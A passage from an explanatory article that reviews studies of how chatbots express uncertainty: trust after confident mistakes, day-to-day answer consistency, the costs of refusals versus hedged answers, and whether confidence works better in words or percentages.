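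Trust also fell more on average after high confidence (by 0.57 points) than after low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident mistakes especially harshly, and that developers may do better to make chatbots too cautious than too confident. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that high confidence raised trust at first, so it had further to fall.

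### Different answers on different days

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once can't see how much the answer would change if they asked again. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same public-interest questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then checked repeated responses to 22 of the questions, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Among other things, they assessed whether the answers were consistent from day to day and whether the chatbots communicated uncertainty.

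Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. Only a handful were clearly inconsistent, including one case in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. More often, chatbots left out a necessary qualification, presenting outdated information as current or giving the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Readers assume that a flat statement needs no qualification, so a reader in Scotland who gets the English rule has no reason to look further. The right hedge depends on the error. "I'm not sure" would suit a model whose answer changes from Sunday to Monday, but a model that consistently gives the English rule should add "in England".

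Chatbots don't always give the same answer to an easy question. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) describes a new Google DeepMind test that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. A user who has received several correct answers to a simple question could still get a wrong one, worded just as confidently.

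### Reactions to refusals

None of these experiments tested how people react to a plain refusal. The hedged responses in Kim and colleagues' study all included an answer, and the chatbots in the studies of explanations and confidence labels also gave answers. The nearest evidence is from *Relying on the Unreliable*, which found that only 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, maybe it's". A near-refusal may therefore have much the same effect as a refusal, even when an answer follows.

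If a refusal leaves people where they would be without AI, Kim and colleagues' no-AI group gives a rough estimate of its effect. Compared with that group, people who saw a plain answer did about 11 percentage points better when it was right and 32 points worse when it was wrong. An error therefore did about three times as much harm as a correct answer did good, which makes *L* about 3 in the earlier formula. With that value, the AI should give a plain answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

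For answers with a first-person hedge, the benefit was again about 11 points, but the harm was only 13, which lowers the threshold to about 53%. On these figures, a hedged answer would serve people better than a plain answer or a refusal between 53% and 75%.

These thresholds depend on conditions that often won't hold. In the group without AI, 93% of answers drew on an internet search, but people who get a refusal may not search. They might give up, rephrase the question or try a chatbot more willing to guess. The figures also come from only eight questions. And an error about a real patient's medicine could do far more than three times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

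### Words or numbers

This research supports both Kent's poets and his mathematicians. Numbers can distinguish a confidence of 0.6 from 0.7, which "probably" can't do reliably, and they don't depend on a language's politeness conventions. Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact.

But a percentage is precise only if readers know what it measures. Some interviewees took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so it didn't need checking again. Several switched between interpretations during the same interview.

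In the experiment, participants' initial trust was lowest with percentages. It was significantly lower than with labels, though the difference was small (0.13 standard deviations). This doesn't make percentages a worse format, since "30%" may sound less reassuring than "low confidence", and lower trust is appropriate when an answer is doubtful. Because none of the indicators matched the answers' correctness, the experiment can't show which format would help people most if the confidence scores were accurate.

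One reason to express uncertainty in words is that people often misread numerical probabilities and find words more intuitive, according to earlier research that Kim and colleagues review. Words also fit into the sentence they qualify, so readers are less likely to miss them. And "Probably, unless you live in Scotland" is more useful to a tenant than "70%".

A chatbot can combine a word with a number, as in "probably (about a 70% chance that this is right)". The number narrows what readers might take "probably" to mean, and the phrase "that this is right" rules out other interpretations of the percentage. Some guidance on consent forms for medical research similarly advises researchers to give typical figures when they first use words such as "rare".

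The better format also depends on the model. Tao and colleagues found that percentages were more informative than hedges for GPT-5 but not for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a percentage to Claude Sonnet 4's hedges would therefore have made them more precise but less reliable.
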